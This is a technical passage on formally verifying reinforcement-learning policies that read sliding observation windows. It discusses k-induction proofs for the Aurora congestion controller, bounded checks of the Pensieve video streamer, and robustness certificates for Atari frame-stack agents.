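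step(x₁, x₂) and … and step(x_k, x_{k+1}) and not bad(x₁) and … and not bad(x_k) and bad(x_{k+1}).

If both queries return UNSAT, no run of any length reaches a bad state.

The step query has no start condition because it represents a stretch somewhere in the middle of a run, so the method leaves the memory at the start of the stretch unconstrained. The stretch may therefore begin in a state that no run reaches, which makes a SAT answer inconclusive. The verifier then increases k, so that a stretch starting in an unreachable state must contain more steps of good behaviour before the violation. In an illustrative example from Amir and colleagues, sequences of k and k + 1 steps lead to the bad window, but no sequence of k + 2 steps does, which completes the proof.

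An "eventually" property needs only one query. A run violates it if, from some moment on, no state is ever good again. Such a run contains stretches of k non-good states for every k, so it is enough to find one k for which no such stretch exists. This is the formula in whiRL 2.0:

step(x₁, x₂) and … and step(x_{k−1}, x_k) and not good(x₁) and … and not good(x_k).

No base query is necessary, because an UNSAT answer covers stretches at the beginning of a run as well as later ones. The proof also establishes more than the property requires, replacing "eventually" with "at least once in any k consecutive decisions".

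A small policy shows how this works. Let every reading lie between 0 and 1, let the window hold the newest reading u and the previous one v, and let the output be

N(u, v) = u − v + 0.6,

where a positive output raises the sending rate. The only rule for a step is the shift constraint, so each new reading can be anything in the range. The output is zero or less only if the reading has dropped by at least 0.6, for example from 1 to 0. That is possible, so the query for k = 1 is SAT. Two such outputs in a row would need a total drop of 1.2, which doesn't fit in the range. The query for k = 2 is UNSAT, and the policy raises its rate at least once in every two decisions, for ever.

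If the constant is 0.1 instead of 0.6, ten drops fit in the range and the proof needs k = 11, although the window still has only two entries. If the constant is 0, two equal readings give an output of 0 that can repeat forever, so the query is SAT for every k.

### What the shift constraint contributes

Without the shift constraint, every copy of this small network could have the window (0, 1) as its input, and the query would be SAT for every k. The proof works only because the newest reading in each window must also be the older reading in the next.

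For Aurora, whiRL's step relation places few constraints on each new reading, so the overlap between windows is almost the only link between one decision and the next. The overlap also makes the query smaller. Five separate windows of ten readings each contain 150 numbers, but five overlapping windows contain only 14 different readings, or 42 numbers. For two windows, the count falls from 60 to 33. Amir and colleagues limit the search further by tightening numerical bounds.

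### Alternating between search and proof

Since nobody knows in advance whether a property holds, whiRL 2.0 alternates between searching for a violation and searching for a proof. For a given k, it first runs bounded model checking, where a SAT answer refutes the property. If the answer is UNSAT, it tries k-induction at the same k, where UNSAT proves the property and SAT is inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, it increases k by one and repeats both queries until it proves or refutes the property or runs out of time.

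For Aurora's safety properties, this loop ends in the first round because Eliyahu and colleagues defined every window as a legitimate starting state, and Amir and colleagues keep that choice. Bounded model checking at k = 1 then checks whether any window in range is bad. If one is, the property is false by definition. Otherwise it is true, so larger values of k add nothing. A larger k can rule out impossible memories when only the step query leaves the start unconstrained, but not when the definition of the system does. The violation of property 3, in which Aurora fails to slow down under heavy loss, would therefore stand even if no connection could ever produce the window.

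For "eventually" properties, bounded model checking searches for a loop that could repeat forever, while k-induction searches for a stretch of k non-good windows. Because every window can start a run, any stretch that k-induction finds is a run of the model. It is inconclusive only because the next decision may be a good one.

If readings lie in closed, bounded ranges and the shift is the only rule, any property that holds for every endless sequence of readings can be proved by raising k far enough. If stretches that block the proof existed at every length, one could construct an endless one as their limit, and it would violate the property. The k required may be far beyond what a solver can handle. If the property is false but every run that violates it is endless and never repeats a window exactly, neither query ever gives a definite answer.

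### The two proofs

Amir and colleagues report proofs of two properties, which they say they formulated as in the earlier whiRL paper. The first, as they describe it, is that Aurora eventually raises its rate when conditions are excellent, with low latency and no loss. The proof took a few seconds at k = 2. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when conditions are poor, which needed k = 5 and about 4.5 hours to prove. They ran the experiments on a six-core desktop computer with 32 GB of memory.

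The second result corresponds to the earlier property 4, where conditions are poor if all ten sending ratios are at least 2 while delay stays flat and close to its minimum. If such conditions begin and persist, they fill the window after ten readings. The proof shows that at least one of the five decisions from that point on lowers the rate. Each decision after the first adds one reading, so a cut comes by the fourteenth bad interval.

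The property doesn't constrain the size of the rate cut or the other four decisions. Four outputs of 1 and one output of −0.01 would satisfy the property and raise the rate by about 10% every five intervals, on a link that already loses half its packets. Ruling this out would take a different property, such as one about the sum of five consecutive outputs.

The proof settles the cases that the earlier search left open, where the check of Property 4 timed out after 24 hours on loops of nine and ten decisions. No run can have five decisions in a row without a cut, so a loop of any length must include one. The proof also covers runs that never repeat, which a search for loops cannot do.

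The earlier tool needed only minutes to search for loops of five decisions, while the induction query for k = 5 took hours. Both queries contain 240 ReLU units, but a loop of five has only five different readings, or 15 free numbers, while the induction query has 42. The extra freedom in the starting window is probably why the induction query took longer.

### Proofs that include impossible histories

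The last window in the query holds nine arbitrary readings and one modelled reading at k = 2, and six arbitrary and four modelled at k = 5. By the warm-up rule, a window of ten has no neighbouring arbitrary readings only if nine modelled steps come before the checked decision. Both proofs therefore cover histories that cannot occur, such as latency ratios that fall while every gradient is positive.

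This makes the proofs stronger, because they still cover every real run. They don't depend on a model of how links behave, which could be wrong. They also cover whatever the software writes into the window at the start of a connection, so the separate check from the reset start is unnecessary. The proofs don't cover windows outside the chosen ranges.

Induction can need a large k when a property is true of real histories but false of some impossible ones. Suppose a version of Aurora raises its rate under excellent conditions but lowers it if two neighbouring readings contradict each other. On real connections, this controller always speeds up under excellent conditions. In the induction query, though, the verifier can place a contradictory pair in the two newest positions of the first window. The pair moves one place at each step and is still inside the ninth window, so the query is SAT up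 to k = 9, and k = 10 is the first value that can give a proof. If the trigger is instead a single reading that no link produces, it remains for ten windows, so k has to reach 11, one more than the window length. That query would have 528 ReLU units, more than twice as many as the one that took 4.5 hours.

Even then, the proof succeeds only if the step relation prevents new contradictions from entering, and whiRL's does not. The verifier could supply a new contradictory reading whenever an old one drops out, so the query would be SAT at every k. For a controller like this one, adding the linear equation between latency ratios and gradients to every window would take far less computation and would remove that kind of contradiction even at k = 1.

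Neither proof needed to exclude the impossible histories, since Aurora passed with them included. But if whiRL 2.0 worked upwards through k, as its procedure prescribes, then k = 4 was SAT for the second property. This means that, in the model, Aurora can make four decisions in a row without cutting its sending rate after at least ten readings of heavy loss. The SAT result doesn't show whether this can happen on a real link, but that matters less given the proof at k = 5.

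### Ignoring older readings

whiRL 2.0 also lets the user remove input fields from a query. Amir and colleagues give Aurora's window as an example. A property might hold whatever values the five older readings take, and the verifier could then disregard them.

In a query of several steps, this changes how memory passes from one step to the next. Normally a reading that moves from the fifth place to the sixth keeps its value. If the query ignores the sixth place, the verifier can assign any value there, and a different one at each step. Half of the window is then unconstrained at every decision rather than only at the first. An UNSAT answer still proves the property for the full system, because the reduced query allows every behavior that the full query allows. A SAT answer may be spurious, so whiRL 2.0 then returns to the original query.

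Dropping old readings works only where the property doesn't depend on them. In the small policy above, ignoring the older reading lets the verifier use a newest reading of 0 and an older reading of 1 at every decision, so the proof at k = 2 no longer works.

Amir and colleagues interpret a successful proof of this kind as evidence that the policy depends essentially on the recent readings alone. A more careful interpretation is that whether this one property holds doesn't depend on the older readings, although the size of the output still might. The idea is plausible for Aurora, since Jay and colleagues got about the same reward with a window of two. However, in their summary of the case studies, Amir and colleagues list the option as used for Pensieve, a video streamer, and DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computer cluster, but not for Aurora.

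### Searching for the worst case

Because k-induction cannot prove a safety property that fails at k = 1, Amir and colleagues use binary search to measure how badly the property fails. Each query examines a single decision.

The first search covers excellent conditions, in which Aurora should not slow down but sometimes does. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the query keeps every latency gradient between −ε and ε, every latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε, and every sending ratio at 1. The query tests whether the output can be as low as the value halfway between 0 and a large negative number. If the result is SAT, the search moves to lower values, and if it is UNSAT, to higher ones. It stops when the highest value known to be impossible and the lowest value known to be possible are within a precision η of each other. Searching between −10 and 0 with η = 0.01 takes ten queries.

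The search finished in a few seconds, but the paper doesn't give the bound. A bound of −2, for example, would mean that no single decision cuts the rate by more than about 5%, but fifteen consecutive cuts of nearly that size would still halve the rate.

The second search fixes the output at zero or more and varies the input. The user gives an upper limit P on the sending ratio, and the search raises the lower limit until the query becomes UNSAT. The result is a range of packet loss within which Aurora always slows down. The procedure stops when the two candidates for the lower limit are no more than 1 apart, which is coarse because a sending ratio of 2 means that half of the packets are lost and a ratio of 3 means two thirds. The procedure also assumes that the network slows down when all ratios equal P, so if every query returns SAT, it returns P as the lower limit without checking it.

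Amir and colleagues call these results invariants, but they describe only what the network does with one window, if that window lies in the range. The search does not check any steps, so these are not inductive invariants in the sense of a set that no step can leave.

The second search showed that networks that earn similar rewards in training can respond quite differently to heavy loss. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same average reward as the original. For some copies, every window that violated the property had a highest sending ratio at least twice its lowest. For others, only the absolute level of the ratios mattered.

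Whether the violations in the first group matter depends on whether their starting memory can occur. For a lone sender on an overloaded link of fixed capacity, neighbouring sending ratios differ by at most 2.5% if the outputs stay between −1 and 1, so the ratio can change by a factor of at most about 1.25 over the nine steps from the oldest reading to the newest. No window on such a connection can contain one ratio that is twice another, so the violations are spurious there. On a link with other traffic, loss can double from one interval to the next, so the violations may be real.

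### Two results that cannot both hold

The proof at k = 2 conflicts with the earlier paper. Amir and colleagues describe the property as eventually raising the rate under excellent conditions. Eliyahu and colleagues had reported that Aurora violates a property with the same description, also at k = 2, by repeatedly lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum.

Only one of these results can be right if both use the same network, ranges and step relation. The loop is an endless series of windows without an increase, so its consecutive windows would make the induction query SAT at k = 2 and at every larger k. Both methods allow any starting window, so impossible histories do not explain the difference.

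One explanation is that whiRL 2.0 proved a weaker property. The earlier paper has three "eventually" properties: under excellent conditions Aurora changes its rate (property 1) and raises its rate (property 2), and under poor conditions it lowers its rate (property 4). Amir and colleagues write that the earlier work had formulated two such properties that the first tool could not verify. That description fits properties 1 and 4, which whiRL had neither proved nor refuted, but not property 2, which it had refuted. When they introduce their first binary search, they also mention that earlier work had shown Aurora slowing down under excellent conditions. The only such counterexample in the earlier paper is the loop that refutes property 2.

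However, Amir and colleagues' own description suggests that the property requires an increase and not merely a change, since they explain that the system should "eventually output positive values". The slides of their conference talk support both readings. One slide lists only two "eventually" properties, an increase under excellent conditions and a decrease under poor ones. A later table lists "eventual change" and "eventual increase" separately, with the numbers 1 and 2 from the earlier paper. The table also gives k = 2 for "eventual increase", but this doesn't settle the question because both the old violation and the new proof have that depth.

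The two papers may also have verified different networks. Jay and colleagues' Aurora has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, while Amir and colleagues describe a single hidden layer of 48. Because the totals match, this may be a loose description of the same network, but it may also be a different architecture. In an experiment with several copies, Amir and colleagues found that retraining alone can change which properties hold.

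If the proof shows only that the sending rate changes, the sender could still slow down forever on an idle link. If it shows that the rate increases, but for a different neural network, both papers are right and the earlier failure came from one training run.

The published software could show whether the query for the first proof looks for outputs of exactly 0 or for outputs of 0 or less. *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), the record that accompanies the paper, contains the code and the original experiments, according to its description, which doesn't state the properties.

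Two checks need no verifier. The first is to run the network from the record on the simplest candidate for a loop, the steady window with flat, minimal delay and no loss. That window can follow itself, so if the output is zero or less, an eventual increase cannot be proved for that network at any k. The second is to run the same network on the two windows of the earlier loop, which the first tool found within seconds. If either output is positive, the two papers verified different networks. If neither is, the proof at k = 2 must concern a different property, different input ranges or a different step relation.

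## Pensieve video streaming, its empty first history and its linked inputs

An online video player downloads a video in short chunks and keeps the ones it has not yet shown in a playback buffer. The server offers each chunk at several bitrates, and the player picks one before each download. Higher bitrates give a sharper picture but larger files, so the picture freezes if the player picks a bitrate too high for the connection and is needlessly blurry if it picks one too low. Pensieve (Mao et al., 2017) makes this choice with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Congestion controllers have to work from any point in a connection, but every Pensieve video begins in the same way, so a verifier can specify the starting memory exactly.

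### What the network receives

Pensieve chooses a bitrate after each download finishes. Its network then receives

- the throughput, or download speed, of each of the last eight chunks,
- the download time of each of those eight chunks,
- the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate,
- the amount of video in the buffer, in seconds,
- the bitrate of the last chunk, and
- the number of chunks left in the video.

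Pensieve's input consists of 19 numbers plus one for each bitrate. Two lists of eight among these numbers form the observation window. Eliyahu and colleagues count 384 neurons in the network, eight times as many as in Aurora's. The original network outputs a probability for each bitrate, but whiRL handles only deterministic policies, so they trained a version that always takes the bitrate with the highest score.

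The simulator that Mao et al. used for training shows how the inputs depend on one another. It works out a chunk's download time from the chunk's bitrate and a recorded network speed. It then takes that many seconds out of the buffer, because the viewer keeps watching during the download, and adds the length of the new chunk. For chunks of 4 seconds and a download time of τ, the buffer goes from b to

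b' = max(b − τ, 0) + 4.

### Seven zeros at the start

Eliyahu and colleagues start from a reset state, in which one chunk has arrived at the default bitrate, the second lowest. At the first decision, each list in the window holds one real entry and seven older entries set to 0. Each step adds a real entry, so the eighth decision is the first with no zeros.

No download could produce those zeros, because a download time of 0 seconds implies an infinitely fast link and a throughput of 0 implies a dead one. The neural network still receives these windows during the first seven decisions of every video, so a query that excluded them as unrealistic would miss real behaviour. They are also common in training, because every simulated video starts with them.

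The zeros matter when a property constrains the history. One of whiRL's two properties for Pensieve applies when past chunks took longer than 4 seconds to download. If a query imposed that condition on all eight entries, the zeros would violate it at the first decision, so the query would be UNSAT whatever the network did. The condition has to cover only the chunks already downloaded. Some queries for this property ran for up to an hour, which suggests that Eliyahu and colleagues encoded it that way.

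The step relation for Pensieve has four parts. The histories shift by one place, the number of chunks left falls by one, the last bitrate in the new state matches the network's choice in the old one, and the size of the last chunk, which the newest throughput reflects, also matches that choice. The relation doesn't constrain how the buffer changes, so a run that satisfies it could have 4 seconds of video in the buffer at one decision, 30 at the next and 4 again after that, which no player does. A counterexample can therefore be spurious even though its starting memory is real. The simulator's buffer formula is piecewise linear, so Marabou could have handled it.

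### Good conditions, poor conditions

Pensieve's counter of remaining chunks falls at every step, so the system never returns to an earlier state. The method whiRL used on Aurora, a search for loops, therefore cannot find any here. Eliyahu and colleagues instead looked for runs from the reset state in which all k decisions are bad, a check they call bounded liveness.

The good-conditions property is that Pensieve should not stream a whole short video at the lowest resolution when chunks arrive faster than they play. For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a violating video of k + 1 chunks in which every chunk after the first had the lowest resolution. The longest lasts 36 seconds.

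Their poor-conditions property requires that Pensieve not keep choosing resolutions above the lowest when the buffer holds a single chunk and downloads take longer than 4 seconds. whiRL found no violation for any k from 2 to 8, with running times rising from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. As with Aurora, they suspect the reward function is responsible, since Pensieve's heavily penalises video freezes.

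The violations in good conditions start from a real memory, but the property can require a higher resolution than the link can sustain. Mao et al. mention bitrates of 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850 and 2,850 kilobits per second. A 4-second chunk at 300 holds 1.2 megabits. If it arrives in 3 seconds, the link carries 0.4 megabits per second and conditions count as good. But a chunk at 750 would take 7.5 seconds on that link, so staying at the lowest resolution is right. A higher resolution is sustainable only when the lowest-resolution chunks arrive in under 1.6 seconds. Eliyahu and colleagues judge that the inputs in their counterexamples warranted a higher resolution, which the property alone does not guarantee.

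Fetching a few poor-quality chunks at the start can also be good planning. Mao et al. trained one version with a reward that strongly favours high definition. It fetched chunks at 300 kbps to fill the buffer quickly, then jumped to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. A twelve-second video is too short to show whether Pensieve is doing this. The violation on the 36-second video is harder to justify as planning, since the video ends before Pensieve can use the saved-up buffer to stream at higher quality. The eighth decision in that violation also follows a full window of fast downloads, so the zeros in the empty first history cannot fully explain it.

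### What eight decisions leave out

At the first decision, the reset start is also the consistent start, because no other memory can occur there. A check that runs from there to the end of the video therefore covers everything that can happen in it, provided the step relation permits every real step. A four-minute video has 60 chunks and needs 59 decisions, so the check would need 59 copies of the network, with about 22,700 neurons. A check with eight copies, about 3,100 neurons, already took an hour.

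With a bound of 8, decisions 9 to 59 of that video go unchecked. At the eighth decision, the window still contains the first chunk, whose bitrate the software chose, so the ninth is the first decision whose window contains only chunks Pensieve chose. The queries also leave out any run in which conditions change midway, such as when a train enters a tunnel after two minutes of fast downloads. The buffer is then full, and the window mixes fast and slow entries.

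The chunk counter may narrow the result further. Eliyahu and colleagues describe their runs as complete short videos. If the query for k = 8 fixes the counter at 8 for the first decision, it excludes even the start of the 60-chunk video, where the counter is 59. If the query leaves the counter free, the UNSAT answer at k = 2 already implies UNSAT for every larger k, because any longer run of bad decisions begins with two bad ones.

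The poor-conditions result is weak under either encoding because a single low-resolution chunk satisfies the property. A player that chose the lowest resolution once and the highest seven times would satisfy it, even though it would freeze repeatedly on a slow link.

### Speed times time equals size

A chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time equals its size. The two histories are therefore tied together entry by entry:

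xᵢ τᵢ = sᵢ,

where xᵢ is the throughput of chunk i, τᵢ its download time and sᵢ its size. Marabou cannot state this relation, because it is a product of two unknowns, and a query that gives each quantity its own range drops it.

If the verifier lets throughput range from 0 to 6 megabits per second and download time range independently from 4 to 15 seconds, it allows a chunk to download at 6 megabits per second for 12 seconds. That chunk would have to hold 72 megabits. If it plays for 4 seconds, its bitrate would be 18 megabits per second, over six times the highest level mentioned above. At 6 megabits per second, a chunk encoded at 1,850 kilobits per second arrives in about 1.2 seconds.

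If all eight entries look like this, the download times meet the definition of poor conditions, but the throughputs are those of an excellent link. A network that relies on the throughputs will choose a high resolution, and the verifier will report a violation that cannot happen. As with Aurora's contradictory readings, neither warm-up steps nor narrower ranges solve the problem.

The relation does not hold for the padding. Zero times zero is not the size of any chunk, so a query that imposed the product on all eight entries would exclude the reset window and every window up to the seventh decision. A correct condition allows each entry either to be a pair of zeros or to satisfy the product relation.

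### Fixing one of the two

Kazak and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2019. They fixed the eight download times, limited each throughput to a range realistic for its download time, and repeated this for 160 different histories. Each query took about 40 seconds, so the 160 queries for each property took about 100 minutes.

Verily checked single decisions with full history windows, so the empty history after a reset played no part. The first property was that Pensieve should pick the highest resolution when one chunk is left, the buffer is quite full and recent high-definition chunks arrived quickly. Verily found many violations, and in 55 of them Pensieve picked the lowest resolution. The second property was that Pensieve should pick the lowest resolution when recent low-resolution chunks arrived slowly and the buffer holds less than 4 seconds. Verily also found violations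 of this property, but they are open to doubt because the simulator adds 4 seconds to the buffer just before each decision, so the buffer value given to the network is never below 4. The 2021 version of the property sets the buffer to exactly 4 seconds, which is what the formula gives when every download takes longer than the buffered video lasts.

Kazak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover all download times, which would matter for an UNSAT answer. Even with only two possible values per download time, there would be 2⁸ = 256 histories, more than the 160 they tried.

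Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed one of the linked quantities, so their UNSAT answers for poor conditions cover only histories with the values they fixed.

It also matters whether a query fixes download time or throughput. If every download time is set to 5 seconds, a chunk at 300 kilobits per second implies a link speed of 0.24 megabits per second, and a chunk at 1,850 kilobits per second implies 1.48. The modelled link therefore speeds up whenever Pensieve chooses a larger file, whereas real link speeds rarely change in response to the player's choice. If the query instead fixes throughput at 0.24 megabits per second, the small chunk takes 5 seconds and the large one about 31. This is closer to the simulator, where the link speed comes from a recording and the download time follows from the chosen chunk. Both encodings are linear because each holds one factor constant in the product of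 throughput and download time.

Neither encoding covers a history in which the fixed quantity takes values that nobody tried. A query could include those histories by surrounding the product with straight lines. For a chunk of 1.2 megabits and download times from 4 to 15 seconds, the throughput falls along a curve from 0.3 to 0.08 megabits per second. The curve bends downwards towards the time axis, so it lies below the straight line between its ends:

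x ≤ 0.38 − 0.02τ.

Tangent lines below the curve give the lower limit. Every real pair satisfies these constraints, so an UNSAT answer would prove the property for every combination of download times in the range. The constraints exclude the impossible pair of 6 megabits per second and 12 seconds, because the upper limit at 12 seconds is 0.14 megabits per second. The true value is 0.1, and splitting the range into shorter pieces reduces this small error. Marabou also accepts constraints joined by "or", so an entry could belong to a chunk of any bitrate.

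This would come close to a consistent start for full windows. Link speed can change abruptly from one chunk to the next, so neighbouring entries barely constrain each other, and most of the structure is in the pairing of the two lists.

### The proof at k = 1

Amir and colleagues revisited the poor-conditions property with whiRL 2.0 and reported proving it by k-induction at k = 1. At that depth, the query contains one copy of the network and no shift constraint. It covers a single decision at any point in a video, for any window in the encoded set.

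That set is small in the appendix. All eight download times equal a single number, which ranges from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The throughputs follow from the same number, which removes the problem of the product. The buffer is 4 seconds, and the last bitrate is fixed. Amir and colleagues scale the input for the remaining chunks to lie between 0 and 1, and it may take any value in that range.

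The free counter improves on the reset check because the proof applies to the fiftieth chunk of a long video as well as to the ninth. But the proof covers only histories in which the last eight downloads all took the same time. There are 111 such histories, counting both ends of the range. If the eight entries could vary independently in the same steps, there would be 111⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁶.

The proof also does not cover values between the steps, such as 4.05 seconds. The network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so an unexpected bitrate choice there is unlikely unless two bitrates have nearly equal scores. Giving each query an interval of download times, with the matching linear limits on throughput, would close these gaps.

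On a steady link of 0.25 megabits per second, with a default bitrate of 750 kilobits per second, the first chunk takes 12 seconds to download and each later chunk at the lowest bitrate takes 4.8 seconds. The first seven windows contain zeros, and the eighth contains the 12-second entry from the first chunk. The ninth window is the first in which all the times are equal, so the ninth decision is the earliest to which the proof can apply.

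Amir and colleagues also use a weaker output condition. Eliyahu and colleagues counted any choice above the lowest resolution as bad, whereas the condition in Amir and colleagues' appendix rules out only the highest. On the link of 0.25 megabits per second, a player that always chose 750 kilobits per second would freeze for 8 seconds per chunk without contradicting the proof. The code and experiments in *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* should show whether the solver received the condition as stated.

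| Check of poor conditions | Starting window | Download times | Bad output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazak and colleagues | full, all chunks at the lowest resolution | 160 fixed histories | anything above the lowest | violated |
| Eliyahu and colleagues | one chunk and seven zeros | over 4 s, with one linked quantity fixed | above the lowest at all k decisions | none found for k = 2 to 8 |
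| Amir and colleagues | full | one value, 4 to 15 s, repeated eight times | the top resolution | proved at k = 1 |

The violation found in 2019 and the later proof can both be correct. Verily's counterexamples may have involved a middle resolution, a buffer below 4 seconds or unequal download times, none of which the proof covers. The networks may also differ, since Kazak and colleagues used the released Pensieve model and Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own.

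None of the three checks covers a slow connection whose speed varies, with download times of, say, 5, 14, 6 and 12 seconds. Such histories are ordinary for a video player. Some of the data Mao et al. used to evaluate Pensieve came from phones streaming video over 3G on buses and trains in Norway.

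## Image policies that read a stack of frames

A policy that plays a video game from the screen has thousands of inputs, compared with a few dozen for Pensieve, but its memory is still a short observation window. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network (DQN) to play Atari 2600 games. The network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A single image is not enough for this. In Pong, a table tennis game, for example, one image shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The network therefore receives the last four images together, as a frame stack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists four frames as the typical input for DQN, and notes that stacking helps the network infer movement without a recurrent model.

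Before stacking, the software shrinks each colour image from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84 grey values, so a frame has 7,056 numbers and a stack of four has 28,224. Atari agents also skip images. In *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022), each decision lasts for four images, and the game runs at 60 images per second. The oldest frame in the stack is therefore 12 images behind the newest, so the policy's memory reaches back a fifth of a second.

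### Filling the stack at reset

At the first decision, the game has produced only one of the stack's four images. The agent in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* repeats that image to fill the stack. The frame-stacking code in Gymnasium, a library of test environments for reinforcement learning, does the same by default (the "reset" option). It can also fill the older places with zeros, which for a screen means black images (the "zero" option), or with padding the user supplies. The older version of this code, in Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers*, always repeated the first image.

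The first stack after a reset depends on whether it is filled with black images or copies of the first image, so a query has to use the same filling as the agent. Like the zeros in Pensieve's first history, black images do not occur in ordinary play. A repeated image is harder to spot because it looks like a moment when nothing moves. A query that requires the ball to move between neighbouring frames wrongly excludes the first stack of every game. With either filling, the fourth decision is the first based on four different images from the game, so a proof that relies on warm-up steps needs a separate check of the first three decisions.

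If the camera or screen capture distorts the first image before the software copies it into all four places in the stack, the four copies have the same distorted pixels. A verifier that varies the four places separately can include inputs in which a still picture seems to move, which the software could never produce at the start.

### One frame in four inputs

After the start, each new image stays in the stack for four decisions. An unrolled query over five decisions has five stacks. If each stack has its own variables, the query has

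5 × 4 × 7,056 = 141,120

input variables. But the stacks overlap, as Aurora's windows do, and contain only eight different images. If the query uses one set of variables per image, it needs

8 × 7,056 = 56,448.

This reduces the number of variables by a factor of 2.5, which approaches 4 as the number of decisions grows. If the run begins at reset with a repeated first image, there are only five distinct images, or 35,280 variables.

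A query can also keep all 141,120 variables and add 84,672 equalities between duplicate variables. The two versions have the same solutions. Errors arise when the query omits the equalities, or when the verification method bounds each copy of the network separately and so cannot use them.

The query is still large when the network copies share pixels. The 2013 network has 9,248 ReLU units, so five copies have 46,240. By comparison, the Aurora query that took whiRL 2.0 about 4.5 hours had 240 ReLU units.

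A second obstacle is that nobody has a short formula for which images can follow one another. An unconstrained initial stack could contain four unrelated images or random static, and warm-up steps would help as little here as with Aurora. The methods below avoid this problem by taking frames from real or simulated play and checking how a small amount of noise could affect the policy. The original frames are then consistent with one another, but the question remains of what noise the three older frames may already carry.

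### Noise that enters once

In a simple example, a policy reads a stack of two frames from a game with a single pixel. The screen is still, so the true pixel value is always 0.5, and the sensor adds an error of at most 0.1 to each frame. The policy subtracts the older reading from the newer one and moves the paddle if the difference is at least 0.15. It should never move the paddle on a still screen.

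Suppose the sensor adds an error to each image once, and the image keeps that error in every stack it appears in. An older reading of 0.4 and a newest reading of 0.6 differ by 0.2, which is enough to move the paddle when it shouldn't. But this can't happen at two decisions in a row. The two differences add up to the third reading minus the first, because the middle reading cancels. That total is at most 0.2, and two false moves need at least 0.3.

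If each stack has its own noise, the verifier can set the middle image to 0.6 when it is the newest frame and to 0.4 one step later, when it is the older one. Both differences are then 0.2, and the verifier reports two false moves in a row. This violation is spurious because the sensor recorded the image only once.

The opposite shortcut is to vary only the newest frame and keep the older one clean. The difference can then be at most 0.1, so the verifier finds no false moves and misses a real failure.

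| Noise in the query | One false move | Two false moves in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One error per image, shared by the stacks | possible | impossible |
| Separate errors for each stack | possible | possible (spurious) |
| Error in the newest frame only | impossible (missed) | impossible |

Proofs that use separate noise are still valid, because separate noise allows everything that shared noise allows. The two are equivalent for a single decision on a full stack, since each image appears only once. When the older frames are encoded as clean, an UNSAT answer holds only if the sensor was perfect until the latest image.

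Sharing a frame's noise across decisions is the wrong choice when the same stored frame can look different at each decision. This can happen if an attacker can rewrite the memory where the agent keeps its old frames, or if faulty hardware corrupts them each time the agent reads them.

### Certificates for one decision at a time

The certification methods in the rest of this section are early work from 2020 and 2021, so their results don't indicate what current methods can achieve.

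*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), by Huan Zhang and colleagues, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this model an adversary changes what the agent observes but not the game itself. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), adds that the model can also describe natural noise from sensors. In symbols, if s_t is the true state and δ_t the change at step t, the agent takes the action

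a_t = π(s_t + δ_t),

and the next state follows from s_t and a_t. The change δ_t affects the next state only through the action. If s_t is a frame stack, the next stack therefore starts clean and receives a new change across all four frames, which is the separate-noise encoding.

Zhang and colleagues certify that no change to the input stack within a fixed limit alters the agent's action at a given step. In a deterministic game, certificates for every step can together show that noise alters no action in the whole game. If noise cannot alter the first action, the game produces the same second image as it would without noise, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. This covers persistent noise without unrolling, because each certificate already allows for every noisy version of its stack.

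The argument needs a certificate at every step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) notes that if even one is missing, the guarantee on the total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute. This requirement is severe in Pong because the agent's action hardly matters while the ball is moving away. Even a complete set of certificates covers only the one game that produced the images.

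If a certificate limits the noise in each pixel, the same limit holds for one frame and for a stack. Many certificates instead limit the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If each of four frames has a change of length b, the stack has a change of length 2b, so a certificate with radius r for four-frame stacks covers sensor noise only up to length r/2 per frame.

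### Certifying the reward of whole games

Kumar and colleagues chose shared noise for their experiments. The adversary distorts each image once, when the agent first observes it, and the distortion stays with the image in later stacks. Kumar and colleagues consider this realistic because an adversary may control what the agent sees without controlling its memory of earlier observations.

In their method, *policy smoothing*, the agent deliberately adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each new observation before acting on it. The adversary has a budget B, the Euclidean length of all its changes over the whole game, and may choose each change after watching the agent's earlier behaviour. If the agent reaches some result, such as winning, with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any such attack the probability is at least

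Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that wins 90% of the time still wins at least 61% of the time if B equals σ, and at least 24% if B is 2σ.

The proof treats the game and the agent, including the agent's memory, as one system that receives one noisy observation per step. The certificate comes from playing complete games from reset, so there is no need to encode how the stack passes from one decision to the next or what it may contain at first. Counting each image once also improves the bound. If each stack were perturbed separately, a distorted image that stayed in the stack for four decisions would count against the budget four times, which would double the distortion's Euclidean length.

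Kumar and colleagues tested Atari agents that used four frames. They ended Pong at the first goal, after about 100 steps, and Freeway after 250 steps. They played 10,000 games per setting to estimate the results without an attack, with 95% confidence. In the short version of Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was higher than an ordinary agent's measured performance under attack. They report that the 10,000 short Pong games took 1 to 1.5 hours on a single graphics card. Unrolling 100 decisions of even the smaller 2013 network would create a verification query with 924,800 ReLU units.

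However, the budget is small for ordinary sensor noise, which affects every pixel. A round of 100 images has 705,600 pixel values, so an adversary that spreads a budget of σ evenly over them changes each by only σ/840. The certificate is better suited to an attacker that concentrates its changes on a few decisive moments.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which runs until one player has scored 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failure to the formula's worst case, in which any distortion can affect all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over from one rally to the next, so an attacker needs a larger budget to do the same average damage in a longer game. The certified budget doesn't grow with the length of the game.

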